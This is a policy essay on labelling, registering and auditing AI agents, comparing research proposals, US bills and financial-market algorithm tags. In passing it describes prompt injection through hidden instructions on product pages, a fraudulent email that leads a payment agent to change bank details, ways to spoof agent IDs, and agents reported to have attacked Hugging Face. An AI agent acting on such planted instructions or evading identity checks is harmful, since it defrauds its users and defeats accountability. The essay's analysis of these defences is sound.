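An inventory describes each agent, rather than recording its actions as a log does. The entry for AP-07 might name the company that built it, its owner (Brandt), the systems it can reach and the date of its last permissions review. Staff can compare the inventory with the log to find active agents that are unlisted, or listed agents that are apparently idle but still have access to the payments system. After a false payment, the inventory would also show them which other systems AP-07 could have reached.

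The difficulty is finding agents that nobody registered. If Palmer gives her password to an agent in her browser, the accounts system receives no actor claim and records Palmer, as before. The firm can look for indirect signs, such as traffic to an AI company's servers or forty records edited in a minute. It can also ask for proof of a person before risky steps. If the accounts system required a clerk to touch a physical security key before changing bank details, an agent in Palmer's browser could not make the change alone, and an investigator would have some reason to believe an entry with only her name on it. (She might, of course, touch the key out of habit whenever the screen asked.)

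The sponsors assert that most organisations cannot reliably tell how many unauthorised agents they have. That is plausible, but their release cites no figures. The 68% figure from the survey that Aembit funded concerns telling agents' actions from people's, not counting agents. Sharif reports that 99.4% of some 1,900 MCP servers had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against replayed messages. However, this was Sharif's own count, and it covers the tools that agents connect to, so it does not show how well companies keep records of their agents.

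The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. According to the sponsor's release, federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. Sabin describes the effect on contractors more mildly, as a push for those bidding on new deals to meet the standards. NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect federal civilian networks, would also add the standards to existing federal guidance. The manufacturer in the example would therefore come under pressure to comply if it sold parts to the US Army, but could ignore the standards if it sold only to private customers.

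Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

The bill's voluntary standards would not reach every AI agent, and an inventory would be read mainly by the organisation's own security staff, not by outsiders who deal with the agent. Gottheimer therefore oversells the bill when he says, according to IANS, that it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". Neither the release nor Sabin's article mentions a penalty for a false or missing entry, so a contractor's main risk seems to be losing government business. Lawler presents the bill as a way to deploy AI safely without stifling innovation, which is consistent with its light demands on private firms.

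Three of the five supporters that the release lists are companies with something to sell. Palo Alto Networks sells network security, GoDaddy sells domain names and web hosting, and Infoblox sells tools for managing and protecting the domain name system, the internet's address book. Infoblox's chief legal officer particularly praised the bill for promoting ways of discovering agents that build on the domain name system. The companies may be right about what works, and two of them call for open standards that would let competitors in, but NIST would do well to test their preferred methods against cheaper ones. The other two supporters, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, are advocacy groups. (Palo Alto Networks' statement refers to the "AI Agent Standardization and Security Act", perhaps an earlier title.)

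Sabin notes that other AI bills had made little progress in the same Congress. Unless this one passes before that Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Objections to detailed records

Some agents start thousands of copies of themselves or of other agents, and each copy may last only a minute. A person updating an inventory by hand could not keep up. The usual proposal is to automate the inventory. Booth and colleagues mention SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to pieces of software, and SCIM, a standard for creating and withdrawing accounts across many systems. The inventory could then list AP-07 once, while each copy would get its own number when it started and lose its access when it stopped.

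Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle for a single firm. If it runs 10,000 copies of an agent a day, each copy makes 200 calls, and each call adds a one-kilobyte log entry, the firm stores two million entries, or about two gigabytes, a day. Costs are very different when a regulator collects a whole industry's records, as with US stock trades. Hash chains are harder to manage at this scale. If many copies share one chain, they have to take turns adding to it. If each copy has its own, an auditor must check thousands of very short chains and confirm that none is missing. Somebody, or more likely another AI system, also has to read all the entries.

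A harder objection concerns work that a person and an agent do together. Suppose AP-07 fills in the new account number and Palmer clicks "save" on it and forty other changes that afternoon. A log that shows only Palmer hides the agent's part, while one that shows only the agent hides the one moment when a person could have stopped the fraud. Booth and colleagues ask how to bind the two identities together where a person must approve an action, and the obvious answer is to record separately who proposed the change and who approved it.

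That fixes the record but doesn't establish how much attention Palmer paid. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a failure mode, and forty approvals in an afternoon might be an example. A log that also recorded what the screen showed her and how long she had it open would help an investigator judge whether her approval was a real check. It could also help Palmer if the screen had displayed the supplier's name but hidden the new account number.

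But an audit trail of agents can also be used to watch staff. Booth and colleagues want to track the origin of the prompts that users give to agents, and prompts can reveal much more than a list of actions. An employee might ask an agent to help word a complaint about a manager, or to check how much sick leave they have left. The log would expose these requests if it kept their full text, but not if it only named the agent.

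A firm could keep the two kinds of record apart, with the actions in the main log and the prompts in a sealed store that it opened only after an incident and emptied after a few months. If the chain contained only a hash of each prompt, deleting the text would leave the chain intact. Hood's draft moves towards this by having the system that approves actions remove personal information according to the operator's policy. But some loss of evidence is unavoidable. If the supplier had complained a year later, the material that could explain why AP-07 trusted the email might be gone.

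Small firms' more basic complaint is that they have nobody to set this up. A company with eight employees probably has no login server that can exchange tokens, and respondents to the Aembit survey often estimated that giving one agent its own credentials takes several days. The standards in the Stop Rogue AI Act are voluntary, so most small firms would not have to do this work, but a small federal contractor might.

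It is probably best to put the work on the companies that sell accounts software and agents, which can build it once for all their customers. Sharif makes a similar argument from the history of HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. HTTPS became almost universal only after browsers and cloud companies enforced it and certificate authorities issued free certificates, whereas security measures that relied on each developer's effort spread unevenly. If accounts software blocked agents without their own identity and automatically logged what the others did, the eight-person firm would have little to do beyond choosing who owned each agent. But it would have to rely on the software company to build the log properly, and would have few ways to check.

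## Agent IDs and a public register: the research proposal and the AI AGENT Act

An audit trail is of little use to a bank or shop that cannot see it. When another company's agent asks a bank to move money, the bank needs a label it can check immediately and a way to find the responsible person if the payment turns out to be fraudulent. In a 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues proposed such a label, a separate identifier for each running copy of an AI system. Two years later, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would make companies that offer agents to consumers register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The two proposals serve different purposes, and several objections to registering agents apply to only one of them.

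### What an ID could contain

Besides the identifier, an ID holds attributes, which Chan and colleagues sort into behaviour (such as past incidents), properties (such as test results), context (such as the instructions the copy is working from) and relationships (the other copies that it created or that created it).

Attributes can be more or less specific. A list of incidents might cover only one copy of an agent, every agent the same user has run, or every copy of the product. An agent started that day will almost always have no incidents on its own list, so a bank would learn more from the product's list. Chan and colleagues expect the histories of single copies to matter more once agents run for long periods.

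The issuer can also show different parts of the ID to different people. The manufacturer's payment agent, AP-07, might have an ID like this:

| Part of the ID | Content | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AP-07:3f91 | Anyone the agent deals with |
| Product information | Test results, known weaknesses | Anyone the agent deals with |
| Incidents | None for this copy; two for the product | Anyone the agent deals with |
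| Agents it created | PAY-02:88c4 | Anyone the agent deals with |
| Instructions | Keep supplier records current; pay approved invoices | An auditor, who certifies that a scan found no attack |
| Principal | The manufacturer; L. Brandt, finance manager | Police with a warrant |

The row on instructions follows one of the paper's scenarios, in which a trusted outside auditor reads an agent's full history, checks it for prompt injections and adds a certificate to the ID. The bank never sees the instructions. AP-07 would probably have passed this check, because the email that fooled it contained a lie about a bank account and no hidden commands.

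Someone also has to decide how long an ID stays readable after the copy stops running. The real supplier complained three weeks after the payment, so an ID that disappeared when copy 3f91 stopped that evening would have been useless.

Defining what counts as one copy of an agent is harder than it sounds. Chan and colleagues suggest an identifier in two parts, one for the system and one for the instance, or copy. If a user reopens a saved conversation, the copy keeps its old ID, since the earlier conversation still affects what it does. If the user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch gets its own ID and a link to the original. A customer who retrains the model on their own data gets a new system ID, because retraining can change how the model behaves.

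A determined user can break the links between an agent and the agents it creates by manually copying the text of one conversation into a new one. To catch this, the company running the agents would have to compare the contents of the user's conversations. Chan and colleagues would consider doing so only in high-stakes fields.

They also claim only modest benefits for the links. In their example of a telephone scam run through sub-agents, the police could instead ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' network addresses, so the IDs might only save time. The scammer could also choose AI companies that issue no IDs, unless the telephone service refused to connect agents without one.

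### Three ways to falsify an ID

Chan and colleagues describe three attacks, which they call tampering, ID spoofing and instance spoofing. A thief could try any of them to get a bank to trust a payment instruction.

Tampering means changing a genuine ID on its way to the bank, for instance by deleting an incident from the list. TLS, the encryption that websites already use, stops anyone in between from doing this unnoticed.

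In ID spoofing, the thief makes up an ID and claims that a reputable AI company issued it. The company can prevent this by signing its real IDs. The bank then checks the signature against the company's public key, which a trusted third party has confirmed is the company's.

Instance spoofing is harder to stop. The thief copies a genuine ID and attaches it to a different agent. The ID's signature is still valid because the company did sign it. The defence is to bind the ID to each message the agent sends. In the payment example, a single signature would cover the ID, the amount, the account number and the time. A thief who copied that message could only repeat the same payment, and the bank could reject a second message with the same details. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard that attaches signed statements of origin to pictures and other media, as one model. Signed web requests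 work in much the same way.

A genuine ID may still contain wrong information, as any signed record may. A bank must also trust whoever issued the ID, a question the paper leaves aside, and even an honest issuer can be careless. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the document that described the model's tests and risks. An ID that linked to that document would have passed every check even though the information was out of date.

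People can also lend an ID, or use a properly identified agent to buy something for someone else. Chan and colleagues compare this to adults who buy alcohol for minors. The lender risks a bad record, but a shop probably wouldn't notice.

Given these problems, the paper recommends limited trials where an agent can do the most damage, such as in large payments and contact with real people. A payment service might limit the number of requests it takes from an agent without an ID instead of refusing it. To encourage the use of IDs, websites could let agents that show one skip the puzzles meant to keep software out. This cautious approach falls short of a legal requirement, but Chan and colleagues do suggest that governments could require certain highly consequential services, such as banks handling large transactions, to ask agents for IDs.

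### Identities held in escrow

The licence-plate arrangement that Chan and colleagues described in their 2025 paper on infrastructure requires somebody to keep the principals' names. They suggested a trusted intermediary, much like the internet providers that identify subscribers to criminal investigators. They left open who could ask for a name, on what grounds, and whether there should be a registry of some agent IDs.

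Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) proposed an answer in August, after a two-day workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry. (Gillian Hadfield was also a senior author of the infrastructure paper.) Applied to AP-07, their design would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer registers AP-07 with a third-party registry and proves who it is.
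2. The registry issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", a code that means nothing to a stranger but that the registry can match to the manufacturer.
3. The manufacturer files an agent profile. This covers the model and provider behind the agent, the tests it has been through, its principal, what it may do and who approved that.
4. When AP-07 contacts another business, that business can ignore the code, confirm that it exists, or ask the registry for parts of the profile.
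5. If AP-07 causes harm, the injured party can use the legal process to obtain the private details, which a neutral escrow holder has kept until then.

The fourth step is the most attractive part of the design. A shop selling a ten-dollar cable has no reason to investigate its customer's software, but a bank asked to send $48,000 to a new account might want to know whether AP-07 was authorized to change account numbers. If the profile listed only "pay approved invoices", the bank could stop the payment. Hadfield and colleagues compare this with the rules for people, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

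The escrow would be slower. Hugging Face needed about a week to learn that OpenAI's agents had attacked it, and a court order could easily take longer. A registry could avoid this delay by forwarding an urgent warning to the principal without revealing the principal's name, or by suspending the code during an investigation. The published outline has no such emergency procedure and would need one.

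"Pairwise" identifiers also force a difficult choice between protecting users from tracking and helping services trace an attacker. In existing login systems, a pairwise identifier is different for each website, so two websites cannot use it to link their records on the same person. If agents worked that way, shops could not use the codes to track a customer's agent across websites. But sharing the attacker's code from Hugging Face would not have helped the other services that OpenAI's agents entered, because each would have seen a different code. Only the registry could have matched them, which makes the registry much more important and a break-in there much more serious.

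Owners can also copy, split or merge agents. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that can follow agents through these changes and that works whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. A registry could not interview the owner each time a 20-millisecond agent was created, so the manufacturer would have to register AP-07 once and have its own software number the copies.

The research proposal argues that agent IDs and a public register would not need a new law or government body, because companies could start with existing standards. A voluntary register would be easier to try, but it would include only agents whose owners were willing to be found. Other owners would have no reason to join until businesses started refusing unregistered agents.

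### What the AI AGENT Act would require

The AI AGENT Act would give providers a reason to register by offering them access to large websites. Its official purpose is "to promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs", and labelling is a small part of it. Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026 with no co-sponsors, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee (*AI AGENT Act of 2026*, U.S. Senate, 2026). OpenAI said the same day that its models had carried out the Hugging Face attack.

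Warner had published a discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, on 29 June (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026). The introduced bill, S. 5051, probably differs little from it. Both are 25 pages long and cite the same statutes, and a summary of the bill by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) matches the draft on the main duties.

The draft covers "custodial user agents", which a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. A large online store, for example, would have to maintain an interface for these agents and let a customer's agent do whatever the customer could do, such as reorder printer ink. In exchange, the agent's provider would have to register with the FTC before the agent used the interface.

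The provider would also owe the customer duties that no contract could waive. The agent could not benefit itself at the customer's expense, use the customer's data for advertising, or act against the customer's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to keep real-time records of its actions. It could not pass its authority to another company's agent unless the customer had specifically agreed and could withdraw that agreement.

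AP-07 would mostly fall outside these rules, because it works in the manufacturer's own accounts system. So would the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were not acting for any customer.

Warner's office describes the register more favorably than the draft's wording supports. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026) promises a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents", but under the draft, providers register, so a company with twenty agents could have one entry. The draft also does not require the FTC to publish the list, although a store would need some way to check it. The draft does require NIST to identify or write standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration.

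The draft doesn't require providers to link each agent to the identity of its human operator, though CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that it would. The draft tells the FTC to write rules that make each request for access on a user's behalf "a verifiable request". The FTC could require the user's legal name, or only proof that the holder of a certain account had approved the agent. Proof of approval would probably be enough for an order of ink, because the store usually knows its account holder anyway. It would be less helpful to police looking for someone who had opened the account under a false name.

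The store would know it was dealing with an agent because the request came through the agents' interface. Chan and colleagues recommended something like this, called "agent channels", in their infrastructure paper. They noted that a service could close the agents' channel in an emergency while people kept shopping. But they warned that agents might soon use ordinary web pages well enough not to need a separate channel.

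Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the Act does not deal with agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. Such agents would not use the interface that triggers registration, so the Act would not label them. A provider that wanted to avoid its duties under the Act could keep using the browser, at least until the platform learned to detect and block its agent.

The customer could read the records on request, but the draft gives the store no right to see them. The customer could also tell the agent in advance to delete them. This protects privacy, but it also helps a customer who plans to use the agent for fraud, because an investigator would then have to rely on the store's own logs.

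The clause restricting transfers of authority may also be weaker than it looks. It covers transfers to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity". If "operated by another entity" applies to the whole list, a provider could split a task among hundreds of its own agents without asking. The customer would still have one company to complain to, but no one could work out what had happened unless the records distinguished those agents.

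A store could turn away an agent if its provider had failed to register, if it repeatedly facilitated fraud, or if the customer had withdrawn permission. The wording is "may", so the store could also let an unregistered agent in, even though its provider would be breaking the law. If a store refused an agent on security grounds, it would have to give reasons and allow the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could appeal to the FTC. The store's report on the refusal would become public, with personal and commercially sensitive details removed. Consumers choosing an agent might well learn more from those reports than from the register.

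A provider that broke the rules could lose its registration and face fines. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation, so a fault that exposed 10,000 customers' data would count as 10,000 violations. The draft bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a customer who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that is much more expensive than expected. The customer could use the register to find the provider, but would still not know whether the provider, the hotel or the customer should pay. The bill would leave such questions to a working group of federal agencies.

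### Registering providers, products or copies

The number of entries in the register depends largely on what has to be registered. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of agent providers, so the table below uses an invented consumer market. It has 500 companies that offer four agents each, and one platform with 50 million users, the Act's threshold. One user in a thousand runs their own agent. The number of copies is based on a Morgan Stanley estimate, quoted by CyberScoop, that 23% of Americans made a purchase using AI in a 30-day period. If the same share of the platform's users each started one new copy a month, the platform would see 11.5 million new copies a month.

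| What the register lists | Entries in the Hugging Face case | Entries in the invented market |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 1 (OpenAI) | 500 companies, plus 50,000 people who run their own agents |
| Products | 2 models | 2,000, or 24,000 a year if each changes monthly |
| Copies | About 1,200, of which 700 joined the attack | 138 million a year |

FTC staff could realistically review 500 companies. With help from outside certifiers, they could perhaps review 2,000 products, but reviewing monthly updates to each one would soon overwhelm them. They could not review 138 million copies, and doing so would achieve little because most would finish shopping without a problem.

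A list of providers would still be useful. If the agents in the Hugging Face case had carried a code that led to OpenAI's entry, Hugging Face would have learned the provider's name, though not which agent had done what.

Listing products helps when a product is faulty. If one version of a shopping agent starts ordering a hundred of every item, every store needs to recognise that version. Governments that publish registers of the algorithms their agencies use also tend to list them at roughly the product level. Another of Warner's bills, the Secure AI Development Act, would create a public registry of frontier AI models (the most advanced ones) that have entered interstate or foreign commerce. That registry probably wouldn't have included the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

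The level also matters for punishment. Under the draft, the FTC's strongest measure is to deregister the provider. If a provider has ten million customers and the fault affects one of its agents, deregistration would cut off many customers who had no complaint. Regulators tend to be reluctant to use such a penalty, and a provider that knows this has less to fear. The power to suspend a single product would be a more credible threat.

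A public register should probably list companies and their products, and leave the numbering of copies to the companies' own systems. An identifier could then have three parts, for the provider, the product and the copy. A store could look up the first two in seconds. The provider would keep each copy's record, so the government would not need a database of everyone's shopping. The provider would have to produce that record for any investigator with a legal right to it.

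### Arguments for registering agents

Hadfield and colleagues mainly want injured people to have someone to hold responsible. They worry about criminals who hide behind agents and, in the longer term, about AI systems with no human principal that run on poorly monitored computers. Registration would let banks, sellers of AI chips and laboratories that make biological materials turn away any agent that could not show a registration. That would make it harder for such systems to get money or equipment, though it would not make them identify themselves. This argument supports checks at a few important points much more than it supports requiring every agent to register before doing anything.

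Warner's office also argues that registration would guard against malicious apps that pose as helpful ones. Its guide to the draft, *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026), cites "This Is Your Digital Life", the app associated with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The concern is reasonable, because a shopping agent may hold a person's email, passwords and credit card. But registration's ability to keep out such apps depends on how carefully someone checks the registrations.

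There is a good argument that registration would help competition. A large store has commercial reasons to exclude other companies' agents, particularly if it sells its own, and it can always claim that they are unsafe. That claim is harder to defend if the FTC has registered the provider and an outside body has certified it. A small company with a good agent could then reach the store's customers on the same terms as the store's own agent. On this view, registration makes it fair to force the store to admit other companies' agents, because it would be unreasonable to ask it to admit software from unknown providers.

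### Privacy and the targeting of users

Chan and colleagues compare agent IDs to cookies, the small files that advertisers use to follow people between websites. If an agent shows the same ID everywhere for a year, the businesses it visits could combine their records and learn a lot about its owner, even if none of them knows the owner's name. The more useful the ID becomes, the more tempting it is to add information to it. A payment company that found a link between certain habits and fraud might want the ID to record those habits. It could then turn away honest people who happen to share them. Chan and colleagues compare this risk to that of software for detecting abusive language, which can be biased against African American English.

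IDs could also help attackers. If logs leak, a thief can see which agents handle large sums and which websites they visit often, then plant hidden instructions on those websites. A detailed public profile makes attacks easier still. An attacker who learns which model an agent uses can look up tricks that work on that model, and test results that reassure a bank may also reveal where the agent is weak.

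These objections are serious when applied to permanent public IDs for copies, but much weaker when applied to a list of companies. Listing a company as a provider of shopping agents reveals nothing about its customers, who in most cases could find the same information in its advertisements. Pairwise codes and short-lived copy numbers would reduce the danger further, but they would also hinder investigators, as described above.

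### Gatekeepers and people who run their own agents

Any register gives power to whoever can remove names from it. If agents become the normal way to shop and bank, a provider that loses its registration loses its business, and its customers lose a service they rely on. The draft is meant to spread this power. Stores must publish their security standards, the FTC can overrule refusals, and several bodies can offer certification. Providers would be better protected than they are now, when a store can just block them, but small companies would find the necessary certificates and lawyers harder to afford than large ones would.

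The problem is worst for people who run agents on their own computers. Chan and colleagues feared that ID requirements would lock them out, and suggested copying Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues security certificates to websites automatically. The draft instead defines a "provider" to include anyone who operates an agent purely for their own use. Someone who downloads a free model to order their own groceries would therefore have to register with a federal agency before using the store's interface. They would also owe themselves all of a provider's duties, including a duty not to harm their own interests.

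This may be partly deliberate, because it gives hobbyists the same right of access as companies, but it would still be strange to put both through the same process. In the invented market, hobbyists make up 99% of the register, and each of their entries is about a private person. A simpler rule would let hobbyists use the store's interface with a code tied to their existing account, and require registration only if they offered the agent to others. The store would already know whom to contact if the agent caused problems. A criminal could pretend to be a hobbyist, but could do only limited damage with one account, and the store could watch for anyone who opened hundreds of accounts.

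### False confidence in a registered agent

People may read "registered with the FTC" as "approved by the FTC". The draft lets the FTC allow providers to register by self-attestation, declaring their own compliance. The FTC or a certification body must evaluate the registration within 180 days. The draft does not clearly bar the provider's agents from large platforms in the meantime, so a malicious app might have six months of access to people's accounts before anyone examined it. American phone regulators have already had to deal with false filings in their own register.

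The obvious remedy is to check providers of high-risk agents before they get access, and to let other providers start with self-attestation. An agent that can only compare prices might then start at once, while one that can spend money would wait until its provider had been checked. The FTC could probably do this under the draft, which lets it set special terms for agents in particular commercial settings.

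Outside certification has failed before. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without carrying out any checks. They also cite 2009 research by Edelman, which found that websites with the TRUSTe certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. Untrustworthy websites presumably had more reason to seek certification.

The draft bars any certification body that a single provider or platform owns, or that gets most of its income from one. A body that three large providers paid equally would pass this test, even though it depended entirely on companies it was supposed to judge. The FTC would also have to presume that any provider the body certified was complying until someone produced evidence to the contrary. Requiring each body to publish how many applicants it rejected would be an easy way to identify any that approved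 everyone.

Even a careful certifier can only assess an agent as it was when tested. Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers to start writing product pages to influence agents, and some to hide instructions that cause unauthorised purchases. After reading such a page, an agent from a certified provider could order forty printers its user didn't want. The registration would be valid and the customer genuine, so the store would need a separate rule to stop the shipment, such as asking customers to confirm unusually large orders.

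## Algorithm tags on orders in financial markets

Financial exchanges have made traders label automated actions for more than fifteen years. Since 5 June 2011, traders on some of the largest American futures exchanges have had to mark each electronic order as manual or automated, under a rule described in CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2012). (A future is a contract to buy or sell something, such as crude oil, at an agreed price on a later date.) Germany began requiring a tag for each trading algorithm in 2014, and the European Union adopted a similar requirement that applied from 2018. India has since extended tagging to programs that private investors write for themselves.

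These rules cover any program that creates or manages an order, whether it is a dozen lines of code or a machine-learning system, so they do not single out AI. Regulators still had to decide how much automation makes an order count as automated, and what to count as one program. A law on labelling AI agents would have to settle both points.

Market accidents such as the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 gave regulators a reason to act. The Dow Jones share index fell 9% within minutes that day, after a clumsy trade by one fund led high-speed trading programs to withdraw from the market. *What is an algorithm?* (Coombs, 2016) gives this background to the German rule and reports on interviews with 20 people who wrote it, used it or had to obey it.

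### One order in three markets

Suppose a trader, R. Meyer, decides to buy 500 crude oil futures on CME. Buying them all at once would push up the price, so she types the order into a program that splits it into 50 orders of ten and chooses the time and price of each over the next hour.

On CME, the label is a single digit in a field called Tag 1028, where 0 means automated and 1 means manual. Meyer typed the original order, but all 50 orders carry a 0 because CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020) defines an order as automated if a program manages its submission. An order is manual only if a person enters it directly and it goes to the exchange whole. Every message also carries an operator ID, in this case Meyer's. A team that runs a trading system can share one ID for automated orders, but each member must use their own for manual orders.

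CME can see that software placed the orders and that Meyer is responsible for it, but not which of her programs was running. This is much like the supplier payment flagged only with "AI" beside J. Palmer's name. Under CME Group's *Point of Order Origination*, her trading system must also send its name, version and supplier when it logs on. That narrows the search a little, though one system may run many strategies.

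Under MiFID II, the EU's main body of law on financial markets, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) requires exchanges to keep separate fields for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and the one responsible for execution. The fields identify people by a national ID number and algorithms by a code of up to 50 characters. If a trader decided to buy shares in Frankfurt and a program executed the order, the investment field would hold her ID number and the execution field would hold the program's code, such as EXEC-12. If another program had made the decision, its code would replace her number, and a regulator could see that no person had picked the trade.

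Firms also report both facts to their national regulator after a trade, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017). Its preamble explains that people or algorithms making these decisions "may be responsible for market abuse".

In India, Meyer might be a private investor who has written her own program and sends orders through her broker's API. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the country's market regulator, requires every algorithmic order sent through such an API to carry an identifier from the exchange. Fifty orders an hour is a very low rate, so her orders would carry a standard tag that doesn't identify the program.

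| | CME | EU exchange | Indian exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for Meyer | Operator ID | National ID number, in the investment field | None in the tag; her broker knows her from her API key |
| Label for the program | 0 (automated) | EXEC-12, in the execution field | Standard tag |
| Change if a program had also decided to buy | None | That program's code replaces Meyer's number | None |
| Who issues the program's label | Nobody; the flag is the same for all programs | Meyer's firm | The exchange |

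The EU record is the most informative of the three, but it has a large gap. Both fields cover only people and algorithms inside the firm that is a member of the exchange. If a customer's AI agent decides to buy shares and sends the order to a broker, the broker leaves the investment field blank and the exchange records the customer's identity. The record doesn't show that an agent was involved, which was also true when the agent worked under Palmer's login.

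### When an order stops being manual

Now suppose the program chooses the price and quantity, fills in the order form and waits for Meyer to click "send". ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) classes this as algorithmic trading. ESMA, the European Securities and Markets Authority, coordinates the EU's national market regulators. It considers trading algorithmic if a computer sets any parameter of the order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a person has to approve the order before it goes out. Meyer's firm might prefer to call the order manual, because firms that trade by algorithm in the EU have to test their programs and put limits on them.

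This test is strict for good reason. If a single click made an order count as manual, any firm could avoid the rules by adding an approval button and paying someone to press it.

ESMA excludes programs that only pass an order to an exchange without setting anything else about it. It also excludes programs that only alert a trader to an opportunity, as long as no algorithm then handles the order. The exclusion for alerts is necessary because reading a computer-generated chart might otherwise count as algorithmic trading. But it also means that if the program alerts Meyer that oil is cheap below $70 and she types in a price of $69.90, the order is manual, although the program had nearly as much influence on the price as if it had filled in the form.

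CME's definitions are less clear about the approval button. They treat an order as automated if "a computer system" generates it, but they also describe automated orders as coming "without human intervention", and Meyer's click is an intervention of a sort. The Q&A that CME published with the rule does not cover this case, so two honest firms could label the same order differently.

ESMA's briefing is not binding, and it does not determine who is named in the record. When a person and an algorithm are both involved in executing a trade, EU rules require the firm to name whichever was primarily responsible, using criteria the firm set in advance. So an order could count as algorithmic while the execution field held only Meyer's number. Separate fields for the proposer and the approver would make that choice unnecessary.

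ESMA's test produces a sensible result for the supplier payment. If AP-07 fills in the new account number and Palmer clicks "save", the change counts as the agent's, because the agent set the detail that mattered. Taken literally, though, a test based on any parameter would also cover an accounts system that fills in today's date. A rule for offices would probably have to list the details that count, such as the payee, the account number and the amount. German regulators did this for trading, listing seven parameters, including price, size and venue.

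Another drawback of a low threshold is that nearly everything gets the label. ESMA says that professional trading without algorithms is now an exception. Haynes and Roberts (2019), in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, found that automated orders made up 84.4% of trading in currency futures on CME between November 2016 and October 2018. An investigator who searched that market for automated trades would have ruled out less than a sixth of the volume. A bare "AI" flag in a company's accounts could become similarly unhelpful once agents did most of the bookkeeping, but an ID for each agent would still narrow the search.

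Some firms wanted ESMA to distinguish simple algorithms from complex ones, which might have kept the label more informative. According to *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*, a study based on industry interviews, most respondents to ESMA's consultation preferred to keep the existing definition, and ESMA did not change it.

### What counts as one algorithm

To give each algorithm its own code, a firm must first decide where one algorithm ends and the next begins. The EU rules require the firm to give each "set of code or trading strategy" a unique code, use it consistently, and never reuse it for another algorithm. Because of the word "or", firms can count their algorithms in very different ways. ESMA complains that some treat trading in many products on many exchanges as a single strategy, while others claim to have thousands. When one code covers that much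 trading, a regulator who finds manipulative orders cannot tell which program sent them. If the firm uses thousands of codes, orders from the program responsible may be scattered across hundreds of them.

ESMA defines an algorithm as a set of decision logic that has a defined trading objective, produces observable behaviour, and can be tested and distinguished from other strategies. The definition is reasonable, but two firms could apply it to the same software and count different numbers of algorithms.

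Germany tried to be more exact by requiring firms to tag the "decision path", meaning the full sequence of automated steps that led to an order. A program that chose the size of an order and then the exchange needed a different tag from one that chose the exchange first. A "material change" in one of the seven parameters also required a new tag. Regulators had considered asking for the programs' source code but decided against it because firms feared for their trade secrets and changed their programs every few weeks on average, and because a manipulator was unlikely to hand over the incriminating code.

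The number of possible tags grows quickly under such a rule. If each of the seven parameters had three materially different settings, there would be 3⁷, or 2,187, combinations. Four settings each would give 16,384. One senior surveillance officer told Coombs that what a firm thought of as a single algorithm might need 5,000 tags.

The regulators left firms to judge which changes to an algorithm were material enough to require a new tag, and their answers varied widely. One firm told Coombs that it had used four tags since it began to comply, while another was issuing thousands a year. One large firm wrote a formula that weighted each parameter to determine when a change had become material. Another gave its programmers sheets of examples and relied on their judgement. Nobody could therefore use the number of tags to estimate how many algorithms a firm was running.

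AI agents would be even harder to label by decision path, because an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can list the paths beforehand. Labels for products and running copies avoid that problem, but someone still has to decide when an updated model becomes a new product. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm after retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to an untested material change.

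### How India treats small users

The Indian rules are the closest of the three to a law on personal AI agents, because they apply to private individuals who run their own software. They also avoid most disputes about what counts as automated. The National Stock Exchange of India's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* treats every order that a client sends through an API as algorithmic, so nobody has to inspect the program or ask what the client was doing at the time.

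A test based on the channel will sometimes be wrong. If Meyer builds an app with a "buy" button and presses it herself, her order carries an algorithm's tag. If an AI agent logs in to her broker's website and clicks the buttons a person would click, it would probably pass as Meyer, at least if it traded slowly. The AI AGENT Act has a similar gap for agents that work through a browser.

Clients who write their own trading programs must register them with the exchange, through their broker, only if the programs exceed a threshold, which NSE gives as ten orders a second. Below that rate, the orders carry a standard tag. For retail algorithmic orders that arrive through a broker's API or app, NSE prescribes a tag that begins with twelve 4s, followed by a 0, 2 or 4. This tag shows that a program sent the order but not which program. The client can still be found, because the broker must issue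 an API key to each client and NSE requires clients who write their own programs to connect from a fixed internet address.

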